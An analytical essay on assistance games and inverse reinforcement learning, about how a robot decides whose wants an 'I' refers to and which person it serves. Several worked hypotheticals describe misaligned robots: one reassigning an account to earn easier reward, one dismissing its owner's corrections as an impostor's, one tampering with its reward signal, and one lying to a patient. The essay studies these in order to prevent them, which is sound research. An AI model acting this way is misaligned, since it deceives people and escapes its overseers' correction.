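The coffee problem involves a limiting case of the block game, in which an action is equally likely under two goals and so leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose H gets up from her usual desk, fetches a cup of coffee and drinks it there. R considers three explanations of what she wants: that H has coffee, that whoever sits at this desk has coffee, and that the one acting has coffee, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because H is both the person at the desk and the one acting, the trip is equally likely under each explanation, say with probability 0.9, and R's probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

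| What H wants | Prior | Chance of the usual trip | Belief after it | Chance of the trip from another desk | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H has coffee | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Whoever sits at this desk has coffee | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The one acting has coffee | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Watching H make her usual trip doesn't change R's belief, however often she repeats it. The belief changes when H spends a day at another desk and still fetches a cup for herself, which is unlikely under the second explanation. R could also distinguish the first two explanations by watching who gets the coffee when a visitor sits at H's desk while she stands at the window, or by asking H whether it should bring coffee to a colleague who borrows her desk.

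The first and third explanations stay at a ratio of five to two, because H is the one acting whenever H acts. Whether any evidence could separate them depends on what "the one acting" means. The phrase could mean anyone who fetches a cup, so that H wants whoever fetches one to keep it, as a rule for everyone. If R fetches a cup and keeps it, an H with this want will be content, so a complaint from her would be evidence against the rule.

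The other meaning is the copied want, u(w, i), where i is R when R acts. H's complaint isn't evidence against this meaning, because a person who wants coffee for herself will complain when a robot drinks it, whether R describes her want as "that H has coffee" or as "that I have coffee". R can't learn from teaching which description is right either, since H would prefer the same actions under both.

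In a CIRL game, R never has to choose between copying H's want and helping H satisfy it, because both players share one reward and no θ can represent the copied want. The designer rules out that want by choosing the set of hypotheses before R has seen H do anything. A designer who leaves the form of the reward open has to exclude it in some other way, since more recordings of H won't exclude it.

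### The robot that washes its own face

Researchers disagree about how much trouble this causes. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell added to the coffee example by saying that a robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises the reward it infers will wash its own face. He called the fix "kind of a minor tweak" and said "You wouldn't lose sleep over this issue".

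A forum post, *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, treats the matter as more serious. It discusses what happens when values copied from humans to AIs refer to the self. One commenter replies that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because an AI that watches a person called human24 try to get a cookie will learn "human24 gets cookie", and will learn "I get cookie" only if someone does special work to make it do so.

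Hadfield-Menell and the commenter seem to make opposite predictions about the same method. The difference lies in the features the learner uses to express the reward. Suppose the reward is w1 if H has the cup, plus w2 if the one acting has the cup. While H demonstrates, both conditions hold at the same moments, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, say 1. Now suppose R acts, and the trip to H's desk reduces the reward by 0.1.

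| Weights (w1, w2) | R brings H the cup | R keeps the cup | R's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | Bring it |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.5 | Keep it |
| (0, 1) | −0.1 | 1 | Keep it |

The commenter is describing the top row, where the learner's model of the world includes human24 and the learner states desires in terms of that model. Hadfield-Menell is describing the bottom row. The standard formalism has a single agent, and "has coffee" is a property of that agent, so when a robot takes the agent's place, "has coffee" becomes a property of the robot. Neither version needs more special work than the other. If the data came from a camera on H's forehead, the natural features would be about whoever wears the camera, while a camera on the ceiling would record H as one person in the room.

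The middle row shows why a designer shouldn't leave the choice of weights to the learning algorithm. Algorithms often choose small weights when several sets fit equally well. Here, penalising the sum of the squared weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, and the robot keeps the cup, as it does for any w1 below 0.55. The grid experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could not have shown this fault, because H and R steer the same robot one after the other, so a reward for the robot's position means the same thing whoever is steering.

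So Hadfield-Menell seems right that the repair is small, though someone has to make it. In the interview he treats the flaw as a sign of a deeper one, that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person doesn't know the robot is watching. The interval from 41/92 to 51/92 is an example of what that assumption leaves out.

The post disagrees with the commenter's answer. It argues that in the real world, a robot that has learned only "human24 gets cookie" can't help well, because it also needs to know why she wants the cookie. The cookie's healthiness, its taste and her hunger all matter. Without the reasons, the robot can't tell when to stop bringing cookies or how to settle a conflict with her other goals. The post compares such a robot to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues one simple goal without limit.

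The bare goal is too crude, as the author says, but the gap is in the learned reward and would also exist for wants without any "I" in them. A host's robot that has learned only "the thirsty get coffee" will also keep pouring for too long. The reward in an assistance game can depend on the whole state, so it can be 1 if H has a cookie and is hungry, and 0 otherwise.

However, reasons add more uses of "I" that the learner has to interpret. If H's reason is "I am hungry", a learner could record it as "H is hungry" or as "the one acting is hungry". Suppose it correctly records that the cookie is for H but records the hunger as the actor's. The reward is then for H to have a cookie when the actor is hungry, and since R is never hungry, R never brings one. So a designer has to check the conditions as well as the goal. Knowing the reason also helps when there are no cookies left, because a banana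 will do if H is hungry but not if she wanted to decorate a cake.

Another difficulty the author raises is that we often want the AI to do what the person would do, not to want the person to do it. If R learns "H washes the dishes" from watching H at the sink, it may hand her the sponge instead of washing the dishes itself. R has to decide whether the reward is for H's act or for clean dishes, and replacing "I" with H does not settle that. The commenter's cookie example avoids the problem because its goal is already an outcome.

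The author's last doubt is whether a rational agent could absorb human values well enough to serve them while keeping them separate from its own, since it would have to promote values it disagrees with. This problem doesn't arise in CIRL, because R starts with no wants of its own. It does arise for a system that already has its own values, perhaps because its makers trained it to imitate people. The commenter also grants that the problem may affect looser plans to "learn human values and then want that". The two sides therefore disagree less about inverse reinforcement learning than about whether anyone will build systems with the reward structure the game assumes.

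### When the robot can see the reward

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* changes what the robot observes by letting it see the reward its action earned after each round. The human's preference may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play starts.

A fixed pair of policies specifies H's action for each preference and the assistant's reply to each action. With ten preferences and ten actions per player, there are 10^20 such pairs, too many to try. The paper gives algorithms for both players that run in a reasonable time and measures them against the best fixed pair in hindsight. H's algorithm plans for both players, rarely revises the plan, and plays H's part of it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action H might take, and each learner adapts when the best reply changes.

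The two algorithms together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of H's actions stand for policies of the assistant, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, these rates give shortfalls of 1,000 and 100, before factors that depend on the number of actions. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63% with a similarly slow-growing shortfall unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that these two classes of computational problem are equal. The 63% guarantee assumes that H runs the prescribed algorithm, which a person in a kitchen will not do.

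An assistant of this kind could respond correctly to "I want coffee" without working out what "I" means. If it gets 0 for keeping the cup and 1 for bringing it to H, it soon learns to bring the cup when it hears those sounds. These rewards would teach it not to copy H's want and keep the coffee for itself, a mistake that no recording of H could rule out. But the reward signal must already measure whether H has the coffee. If a designer wired the signal to a sensor in the robot's own cup holder, the same algorithm would learn to keep the cup, so whose coffee counts is now specified in the measuring instrument instead of in the formula.

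### Requests in words

Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that a person can't describe their goals in words to a system that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and can only show it how they would like it to talk. In an assistance game, a sentence is one of H's actions. H is much more likely to say "I want coffee" if she wants coffee than if she wants tea, so R updates its belief about what she wants as it would if she walked to the coffee pot. The "I" causes no difficulty as long as R has already recorded the sentence as H's action, aH.

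A designer still needs a list of possible θs, but nobody can list everything a person might ask for. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals in ordinary language that can change during the conversation, and calls the result an *open-universe assistance game*. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the world satisfies.

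Exact inference over all possible sentences isn't feasible, so their method, GOOD, uses language models to approximate it. After a round of dialogue, one model proposes lists of goals the person may have. Another compares pairs of lists and picks the one that better fits the conversation. A list gets two points for each win and two points against it for each loss, and GOOD turns these scores into an estimate of how often the list would win. By default, the assistant acts on a list only if the estimate is at least 85% and its variance is no more than 2%. A new list with no losses needs three wins to qualify. If no list qualifies, the assistant can ask another question.

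Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When a rephrasing of the right answer was among the 20 candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while simpler prompts succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the models had to generate the candidates themselves, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods. The ranking can only choose from the goals on the list, which often lacked the right one. A learner with a fixed Θ has the same limitation, but its designer writes the list and can be asked about it.

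In the main tests, assistants helped with grocery shopping, chores in a simulated house and programming. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. A language model played the human from a written profile, and another judged most of the results. Human raters, who checked a subset, gave the two versions of GOOD 75% and 77% for their shopping carts, against 65% for the assistant that used the whole conversation, and 63% and 62% for their household actions, against 44%. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between the human and model judges. Correlating the three methods' average scores in each domain gives the same figures, so each correlation seems to rest on only three points. The judges also differed on the household task, where the model scored one version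 of GOOD 28 percentage points above the other and the people scored them almost equally.

GOOD prompts a language model with the transcript of a conversation between an assistant and "the human", and has it judge which list of goals better represents what the human wants. The model replaces "I" as it turns the transcript into goals, with no separate step for "I" or "my". The resulting goals often don't mention anyone. "No dairy" could come from "I'm allergic" or from "my sister is allergic", and the difference hardly matters for filling a cart.

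Whom a goal refers to could matter more in the house. One test profile describes a person who is going on vacation and wants the robot to put all their valuables in a safe. With one resident, "valuables in the safe" is an adequate goal, but with two, the robot would also lock up the other person's watch. Another profile describes someone who likes to have objects within reach. This means within the person's own reach, but the simulated robot teleports, so nearly everything is within its reach. The phrase contains no "I" or "my", so a designer who checked only for pronouns would miss this case.

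A planner can also do the replacement as an explicit step. *REI-Bench* (2025), which tests how robots handle vague instructions, includes a prompt that tells the model to find the vague expressions in an instruction and work out from the earlier conversation which objects they refer to. The model then rewrites the instruction with explicit names before planning. "Put it over there" might become "put the red mug on the desk". The prompt concerns objects, but a designer could extend it to people and places, then check the rewritten request to see whom the robot has taken "me" to be.

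How reliably a language model can do this unaided depends on the word. In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 1,600 multiple-choice questions about such words in English. The models did very well with "I" but struggled with "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Cues such as quotation marks improved performance on some words and worsened it on others. Quotation matters for an assistant because H may report that her neighbour said "I want coffee", where "I" means the neighbour. These models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, and answering a question about a sentence is not the same as acting on it. Still, the result is a reason to test each of these words separately. For example, if H calls from upstairs and tells a robot in the kitchen to bring the coffee "here",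 a robot that gets "I" right and "here" wrong will know whose coffee it is but leave it in the kitchen.

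## Deciding which person the reward is about

In every calculation so far, R knew which person was H. A real kitchen has faces, voices and phones, and somebody has to decide which person is H before R can learn what that person wants. This step is called the *binding* of H.

### What the definition takes as given

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe H as "a human or principal", a principal being someone on whose behalf another acts. Their game needs no rule for recognising that person because it assumes that there is one principal who stays the same throughout, that both players know who is who, that H's acts reach R already labelled as H's, and that the parts of the state that describe H describe the right person.

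Suppose Ana is H and asks for coffee on a hundred mornings. She then moves out, and Carla, who drinks tea, takes over the flat and the robot. θ never changes in a CIRL game, so R treats Ana's and Carla's requests as evidence about one person. If a coffee drinker asks for coffee nine times as often as a tea drinker, and the reverse holds for tea, Carla will have to ask for tea a hundred times to return R's belief to what it was before Ana's first request.

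R would adapt faster in the games of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* and of Ma and colleagues, which let preferences or goals change. Both games have only one human, however, so they represent the move as one person changing her mind. A robot built this way would learn to bring tea but might keep reminding Carla to take Ana's pills. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the game people are really playing with AI systems is not CIRL, because "it's got multiple people, non-stationary rewards" and a great deal of partial information.

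The players' knowledge of who is who matters most when R reads H's acts as signals. In the block game of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot that expects H to signal takes a first block at the side to mean shape A. If Ana wants shape B but thinks the robot is watching Ben, she has no reason to signal. She then starts at the side half the time, and when she does, the robot builds shape A. A simpler robot that expected ordinary expert behaviour, with a prior of 1/4 for A, would have built shape B every time. Some alignment researchers have criticised signal-reading robots for relying on the human to signal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that such robots respond more to what people do, and so give them more control, even if the model of the human is wrong. Ana's first block does control what the robot builds, but when she starts at the side, she gets a shape she didn't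 want.

That responsiveness becomes a risk if the acts marked as H's come from someone else. An impostor whose move reaches R as aH can steer a signal-reading robot to any goal in one move, just as H can. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* and the game of Ma and colleagues both assume that these acts come from H. Ma and colleagues' game treats the replies in the dialogue as the human's actions, whoever types them.

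The last assumption is that both players see facts such as "H has the cup" without error, as they do in CIRL. A real robot has to work out who has the cup from a camera or a badge. If Ana lends Ben her badge, the robot may record that H has coffee when Ben does. Ma and colleagues mention an assistance game in which the robot sees only part of the environment, but they keep their own game fully observed to focus on preferences. A partially observed game could represent the robot's doubt about who has the cup, provided the designer included both people in the state.

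R can be wrong about whose behaviour it is learning from, whom it should serve, or both. If R mistakes Ben's voice for Ana's but recognises them both on camera, it learns from Ben that H wants tea and takes the tea to Ana, who will complain. If the voice and camera systems both identify H by a badge that Ben is wearing, R learns Ben's wants and satisfies them. Only Ana complains, and R doesn't record her complaints as H's, so testing whether the apparent user is happy would not reveal the mistake.

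### Who asked for coffee?

Ana and Ben share a kitchen, and the robot hears "bring me coffee" from the next room. From the voice, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to Ana and 0.3 to Ben. Bringing coffee to the person who asked has a reward of 1. Bringing it to the other person has a reward of −0.5, because the person who asked goes without and somebody has to deal with an unwanted cup. Asking "who was that?" reduces the reward by 0.1.

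If the robot takes the cup to Ana without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it asks and gets an honest answer, it delivers the cup correctly and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the probability that Ana spoke is p, taking her the cup without asking is worth 1.5p − 0.5, which is more than 0.9 only if p is above about 0.93.

The robot should deliver without asking only if its confidence is above a threshold, which is 1 minus the reward lost by asking divided by the gap in reward between a right and a wrong delivery. Here that is 1 − 0.1/1.5, or about 93%. The threshold rises as the gap grows. If the request were for a prescription medicine and a wrong delivery had a reward of −20, the robot should ask unless it was more than 99.5% sure.

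A robot with H fixed in advance as Ana never asks this question. It takes any voice for hers and expects to earn 1 by bringing her the cup, so it won't give up 0.1 of reward for an answer it thinks it has. It actually earns 0.55 on average. It may well ask which drink H wants, since it is uncertain about θ, but it has no variable for which person the drink is for.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that the reward is about whoever asked. If R belongs to Ana and should serve only her, Ben's request for coffee matters only as far as Ana wants him to have it. Even if R could recognise voices perfectly, it could not tell from that whose wants count.

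### Identity as a hidden variable

A designer who wants R to consider which person the reward is about can add a variable i, the person H refers to, alongside θ. The reward is then 1 if person i has drink θ. The state must identify people by something R can observe, such as "the person at the desk has the cup". If the state recorded only "H has the cup", R would need to know i before it could tell who had the cup.

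A game in which the robot serves whoever asked is still a CIRL game. The pair (i, θ) can replace θ, because H knows both who she is (i) and what she wants (θ), and the act R observes is H's by definition. R again needs to remember only its belief, though a second person doubles the number of hidden states.

The game changes more if the robot belongs to Ana and the voice it hears may not be hers. If Ben imitates Ana while she is out, R hears something that she doesn't. θ is then no longer the only private information, and Ana can no longer work out what R believes about her. The proof that a single planner can solve the game doesn't cover this case. R also needs a model of what everyone else might say, whereas in CIRL it needs only a model of H.

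With the extra variable, R can use what it knows about people's wants to help identify them. Suppose Ana asks for coffee 90% of the time and for tea otherwise, while Ben asks for coffee 20% of the time.

| Speaker | Belief from the voice | Chance of asking for coffee | Belief after "coffee" | Belief after "tea" instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

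After the robot hears the word "coffee", taking the cup straight to Ana is worth 0.87, up from 0.55. Asking first is worth 0.9, so the robot should still ask.

As the last column shows, doubt about who is speaking also makes each request weaker evidence about what Ana wants. If Ana takes up tea, R will at first attribute most of her requests to Ben, so it will be slow to learn that her tastes have changed.

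### An odd request

A request that is out of character for H can make R much less sure that H sent it. Suppose R is 95% sure that Ana is sending the messages from her phone. A message arrives at 3 a.m. asking it to unlock the back door. Ana would send this with probability 0.02, and anyone else who had her phone would send it with probability 0.4. R multiplies 0.95 by 0.02 to get 0.019 for Ana, and 0.05 by 0.4 to get 0.020 for someone else. The probability that Ana sent the message falls to 0.019/0.039, or about 0.49.

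A robot that assumes every message from the phone is Ana's can only explain an unexpected message by changing its beliefs about θ. If Ana wants the door open on 2% of nights and always sends the message on those nights, receiving it moves the robot from 2% to certainty that she wants the door open. A robot that also doubts who is writing moves only to about 50%, because it's 49% sure that Ana wrote the message, and if she didn't, the chance that she wants the door open is still 2%.

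*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* excludes from its analysis acts that are very unlikely under every goal, such as putting a block far away from all the others. It notes that a robot seeing such an act would typically lose confidence in its grasp of the situation and choose not to act. Doing nothing is reasonable for a while, but the next step depends on why the act happened. If Ana has a goal that isn't on the robot's list, the robot should ask her about it. If she slipped, it can wait for her to correct herself. If somebody else has her phone, sending questions about her goals to that phone is useless.

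Asking "Is that you, Ana?" wouldn't help, because a thief would also say yes. The calculation in the shared kitchen relied on an honest answer. Repeating the message would hardly change the probability that the sender is Ana, since she would insist if she really wanted the door open, and so would a thief. R needs a check that Ana would pass and others would usually fail. A fingerprint reader that accepts Ana 99% of the time and anyone else 5% of the time would bring the probability back up to about 0.95.

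These doubts can also work against Ana. Suppose R is confident that she wants a cake finished, and a message from her phone tells it to stop. If R thinks she would hardly ever say this, it will suspect, by the same arithmetic, that somebody else sent the message. The surer R is of what Ana wants, the more easily it can dismiss her corrections as someone else's. A designer can limit the damage by having R obey some requests from anyone. A stranger who stops the cake only delays it, but one who gets the door unlocked may rob the house. So R might stop when anyone asks but unlock the door only when it is nearly certain that Ana is asking.

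### Four ways to bind H

Adding i lets R represent that the label could refer to different people, but a designer still has to decide what makes someone the right person. H could be a particular body or named person, whoever occupies a role such as account holder, whoever is the causal source of the instructions, or whoever fits a description. The table shows the result of each choice in three ordinary cases.

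| H is... | Ana hands over to Carla | Ben types on Ana's phone | Ana and Ben share an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, by face or name | R goes on serving Ana | R ignores Ben if it can check who is typing | R has to pick out Ana's messages |
| Whoever holds the account | R serves Carla | R takes Ben for the account holder | R sees one person with inconsistent tastes |
| The source of the instructions | R serves Carla once she starts giving them | R serves Ben, unless he is passing on a message from Ana | R serves each in turn, if it can trace the messages |
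| Whoever lives in the flat | R serves Carla if she moves in | R serves Ben if he lives there | Two people fit |

Binding by body or name protects best against a stolen phone, but it fails when someone else takes over the person's role. An office robot bound to Ana would still try to bring her coffee after she had left the company. R also has to recognize the right person, which can go wrong because two people can share a name and a camera can mistake a photograph for a face.

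Defining H by a role works well when one person succeeds another, which is why offices use roles. But anyone who gets hold of the role becomes H. If H is whoever controls the account, a thief with the password counts as H, not as an impersonator. The designer can require that H hold the account rightfully, though R then has to find out who the rightful holder is.

Shared accounts cause a different error. Suppose Ana always wants coffee and Ben always wants tea, but R assumes the account belongs to one person, H, who asks for the preferred drink 90% of the time and the other drink by mistake. After five requests for coffee and five for tea, the evidence cancels out and R keeps its prior, say 2/3 for coffee. After six requests for coffee and four for tea, the odds for coffee rise from 2 to 1 to 162 to 1. R is then more than 99% sure that H wants coffee and treats all of Ben's requests as mistakes.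 Asking more questions won't help while R believes that one person is answering them.

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models assign authority mainly by role, to the company that made the model, the business that builds a product on it, and the user, roughly in that order. A message's authority depends on how it reaches the model, so instructions inside a web page or a pasted document normally count as information, not orders. This suits a model that usually can't tell who is typing, and is a sensible defence against strangers who hide commands in documents. But it doesn't help the model distinguish the user from someone else typing in the user's place.

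The reward also has to refer to the right role. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell gives one example in which a company like Facebook explains to its recommendation system what kinds of content it wants to promote. The company is H in that game, and the people scrolling through the feed are part of the world the system acts on. If a designer called both of them "the user", the system's reward could be about the people scrolling while everything it learned came from the company.

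The difficulty with binding by causal source is deciding how far back to trace an instruction. If Ana dictates a message and Ben types it, Ben is the nearest cause, but H should be Ana. If Ana asks for decaffeinated coffee because her doctor told her to, the doctor is a cause of the request, but H should still be Ana. If Ben plays a recording of Ana's voice, the sound comes from Ana but the request comes from Ben. The rule has to stop at the person whose decision the instruction expresses, and R can't identify that person from the order of events alone.

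A description is the most flexible way to pick out the person, but it can fail in the most ways. Two people may fit it, or nobody may, and the robot may be able to change who fits. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if whoever holds the account at the end of the day has the drink that person wants, minus a penalty for effort. Ana holds the account and wants an espresso, which carries a penalty of 0.3, so serving her gives a reward of 0.7. Ben wants water, which carries a penalty of 0.05. If the robot can move the account into Ben's name without any penalty, it gets 0.95 by doing so and bringing him water, even though Ana, the person it was meant to serve, doesn't get her espresso.

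### Pointing at a person inside a world model

All of these bindings need something in R's model of the world for the label to refer to. Designers used to write that model by hand and could include an entry for Ana. A modern system learns its model from data, so its designers have to find out which part of it, if any, corresponds to her. Even if the system answers questions about Ana correctly, its objective may refer to something else.

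John Wentworth calls the general difficulty *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear rather than observe directly. A machine that helps them has to find what those things correspond to in its own model or in the world. Sometimes there is no match. For example, if someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do. Trees are a clearer case because they share a pattern, so examining one tells you about others, and even a machine with a very different model would have reason to notice that pattern.

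Good predictive models seem likely to represent individual people. What Ana did yesterday helps to predict what she'll do today, so a good model of the kitchen should contain something that behaves like her. But if Ana is the only person who uses account 17, a model trained on messages can predict them just as well by representing the account, and it might not represent Ana at all. R would then take H to be whoever uses account 17, though no one decided that it should.

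Wentworth also stresses that people care about how things are, not how they look. If a machine asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds, it may learn to prefer worlds where atrocities happen out of sight. Similarly, if Ana trains a robot by approving pictures of herself drinking coffee, it may learn to produce pictures that she believes show her.

A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argues that designers shouldn't impose a correspondence from outside, because how to handle mismatches between models depends on the person's own preferences. In the kitchen example, this suggests letting H decide some questions of binding. Ana can say "listen to Ben while I'm away", and R can treat this as part of what she wants. But R must know that Ana is H before it can rely on her instruction, so H's preferences can extend or transfer a binding but can't establish the first one.

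Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* separates machines that predict a reward signal from machines that judge plans with their current utility function. Only the first kind has a reason to tamper with whatever produces the signal, and Demski puts CIRL in the second. R could treat the account the same way, judging a plan to move it to Ben by what happens to its current holder, Ana. She would have no espresso, so the plan would be worth −0.05 instead of 0.95. But R would then ignore a legitimate transfer to Carla too. A designer could let R follow only transfers made by the current holder, though R might then try to talk Ana into one. Demski warns that the designer of such a machine still has to define how much the human likes a plan, and that these definitions usually turn out to be open to manipulation.

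Demski also considers how a machine could learn a goal, such as building a bridge, from labelled examples. If the goal is a pattern in what the camera sees, the machine can achieve it by playing itself a video of a bridge. If the goal is a pattern in the machine's model of the world, the video no longer counts. But "building a bridge" could then mean the situations that people labelled as bridge-building during training, and this hypothesis will always fit the examples at least as well as the intended one. More examples can't rule it out, because nobody can label the same example both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

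In the kitchen, a designer might teach R the goal "Ana has coffee" with recordings in which an actor plays Ana. Every recording would fit the hypothesis that the goal is about the actor, but would fit the intended one only if R understood that the actor was playing Ana. Demski tentatively suggests having people judge made-up cases as well, including imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. For example, the designer could say who should get the coffee if Ana is in hospital and Ben is at her desk wearing her badge. For this to work, the machine has to explain its hypotheses in terms that people understand, which Demski describes as a serious problem of its own.

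Another proposal is to look for wants inside the person. In a discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that people build mental models of situations and mark some outcomes in them as better than others, and that their preferences are built from these marked models. A commenter objects that such a search would also find other people's wants. Ana's brain contains a model of Ben in which tea may be marked as good. A scan that collected every mark in her brain would attribute to Ana the taste she imagines Ben has. Even if the designer had correctly bound H to Ana's body, they would still need a rule for which marks in it are hers.

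The same commenter raises a version of the coffee problem. If R copied Ana's model of her surroundings along with the marks, it would act as if it stood where she stands. R needs her way of building and marking models, applied to its own situation. Even then, somebody has to replace the "I" in those models with Ana.

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal identifies H by causal source and defines the causes mathematically. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a theory in which a hypothesis about the physical universe determines which computations the universe runs. A machine using the theory could look for itself and other agents among those computations, without relying on a name or a face. Kosoy built an alignment protocol on this theory, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the protocol as hypothesised and meant to learn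 the user's values and act on them.

The protocol starts with *precursors*, the agents who could have prevented the machine from existing. Ana is one, because she could have decided not to buy the robot. So are the engineers at the factory and many people long dead, so the protocol needs a way to pick out the user. Kosoy suggests taking the nearest precursor, roughly the one with whom the machine exchanges influence with the least delay. The user sees what the machine does almost at once, and the machine soon registers what the user does. Because precursors have to come before the machine, it can't create a new user who is easier to please. The same rule would exclude a daughter born to Ana after the robot started running, however long she lived with it.

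The theory isn't ready for use. Kosoy has no concrete plan for how the protocol would distinguish humans from other precursors. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy writes that it seems to contradict the sort of preferences humans have and that every known solution requires accepting something philosophically strange. The protocol also does little to protect against mistakes about who the user is. Once the machine is confident that it has found its user, it defers to people only as far as that user's inferred values require. If it had wrongly settled on Ben and Ana told it that it should be serving her, it would weigh what she said by how much Ben cared about it.

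## When the human has a double, has lost their memory or is absent

When Ana calls for coffee from the next room, she knows who is asking, even if the robot does not. But an amnesiac may ask for something without knowing which patient he is, and a woman with an exact duplicate may know everything about the pair except which of them she is. Philosophers devised such cases to argue that some wants about oneself cannot be restated using names. If they are right, a labelled reward will leave out part of what people want.

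### Lingens and the two gods

Lewis argued in 1979 that what we believe and want are properties, not propositions. For him, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and a property is the set of possible individuals that have it. Any proposition we believe or want can be replaced by a property. For example, believing that a certain glue dissolves in acetone becomes taking oneself to live in a world where it does. But being hungry matches no proposition, because some people are hungry and others are not in the same world. Lewis claims that we need properties of this kind to describe some beliefs and wants.

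He borrows his first case from Perry. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and his way in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the building. Every page rules out some possible worlds, but no amount of reading alone will tell him that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on the sixth floor. He can still work out who and where he is, because he can see the shelves around him, and the books may convince him that only one person is seeing those shelves and that this person is Lingens.

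Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which world they live in, and so know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, perhaps because each sees every part of their world equally well. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but not a new proposition, since he already knew all the true ones.

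Haecceitists think that two worlds can be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual is which. They can reply that there is a second world in which the gods have exchanged places, and that a god who doesn't know which god he is doesn't know which of these worlds is his. Lewis grants them the second world and supposes that the god learns it isn't his. The god's own world still contains two mountains, and for all he knows he is on either. He knows the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he doesn't know that this sentence would express it, because that depends on which god is speaking.

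The same is true of wants. Suppose the gods look over their world, like it, and want to live in exactly that one. They then have a preference about every proposition. If one of them also came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, this additional want would not be for any proposition to be true.

### Two patients who want the same thing

In Nolan's hospital version, two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in wards that look the same. They learn that they are the two patients, that D is in Ward 1 and has hours of painful surgery ahead, and that E is in Ward 2 and should recover smoothly. Neither knows which he is, and each wants not to be D. Only E has what he wants. The want can't be that D not be D, which is impossible, or that E not be D, which is trivial.

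Let w be the world they share. No reward on unmarked worlds can express their want:

The want requires u(w, D) = 0 and u(w, E) = 1. A reward on unmarked worlds gives w a single number, r(w), which would have to be both 0 and 1.

A labelled reward avoids the contradiction but leaves R with nothing to do. If H is E, the reward for "H is not D" is 1 in every state, and if H is D, it is 0 in every state, so R's actions can't change it. That seems right, because nobody can turn D into E, but the man who has the want is frightened, and R could calm him by telling him that he is E. A designer could reward this with a term worth 1 if H believes he isn't D, but if H were D, R could earn the same 1 by lying to him.

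### One dose of painkiller

A robot can do more for a patient who wants relief than for one who wants not to be D. Suppose there is one dose of painkiller, worth 3 to D, whose pain is worse, and 2 to E. A patient who cares only about his own pain asks the robot for the dose. He thinks there is a 50% chance that he is D.

| | The dose goes to Ward 1 | The dose goes to Ward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The asker is D | 3 | 0 |
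| The asker is E | 0 | 2 |

Lewis draws up a table for Lingens, who has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one in Stanford with the exit downstairs and one in the Widener library with the exit upstairs. The columns are four sorts of world and the rows are the two places he might have in each, which makes eight cases. A good case and a bad one can be in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart.

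The patient expects a reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if the dose goes to Ward 1 and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if it goes to Ward 2, so he asks for Ward 1. The robot has seen the admission records and knows that he is E. With E as H, the labelled reward is 0 if the robot sends the dose to Ward 1 and 2 if it sends it to Ward 2. His reasoning was sound, but he would change his request if he knew he was E.

The robot also learns little about θ from his request. Suppose R assigns equal probability to his wanting the dose to relieve his own pain and his wanting it to do the most good, whoever gets it. Suppose also that 90% of the time, patients ask for what best suits their want.

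| What H wants | Chance of asking for Ward 1 if he knows he is E | Chance if he thinks it even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Relief for himself | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The most good, whoever gets it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

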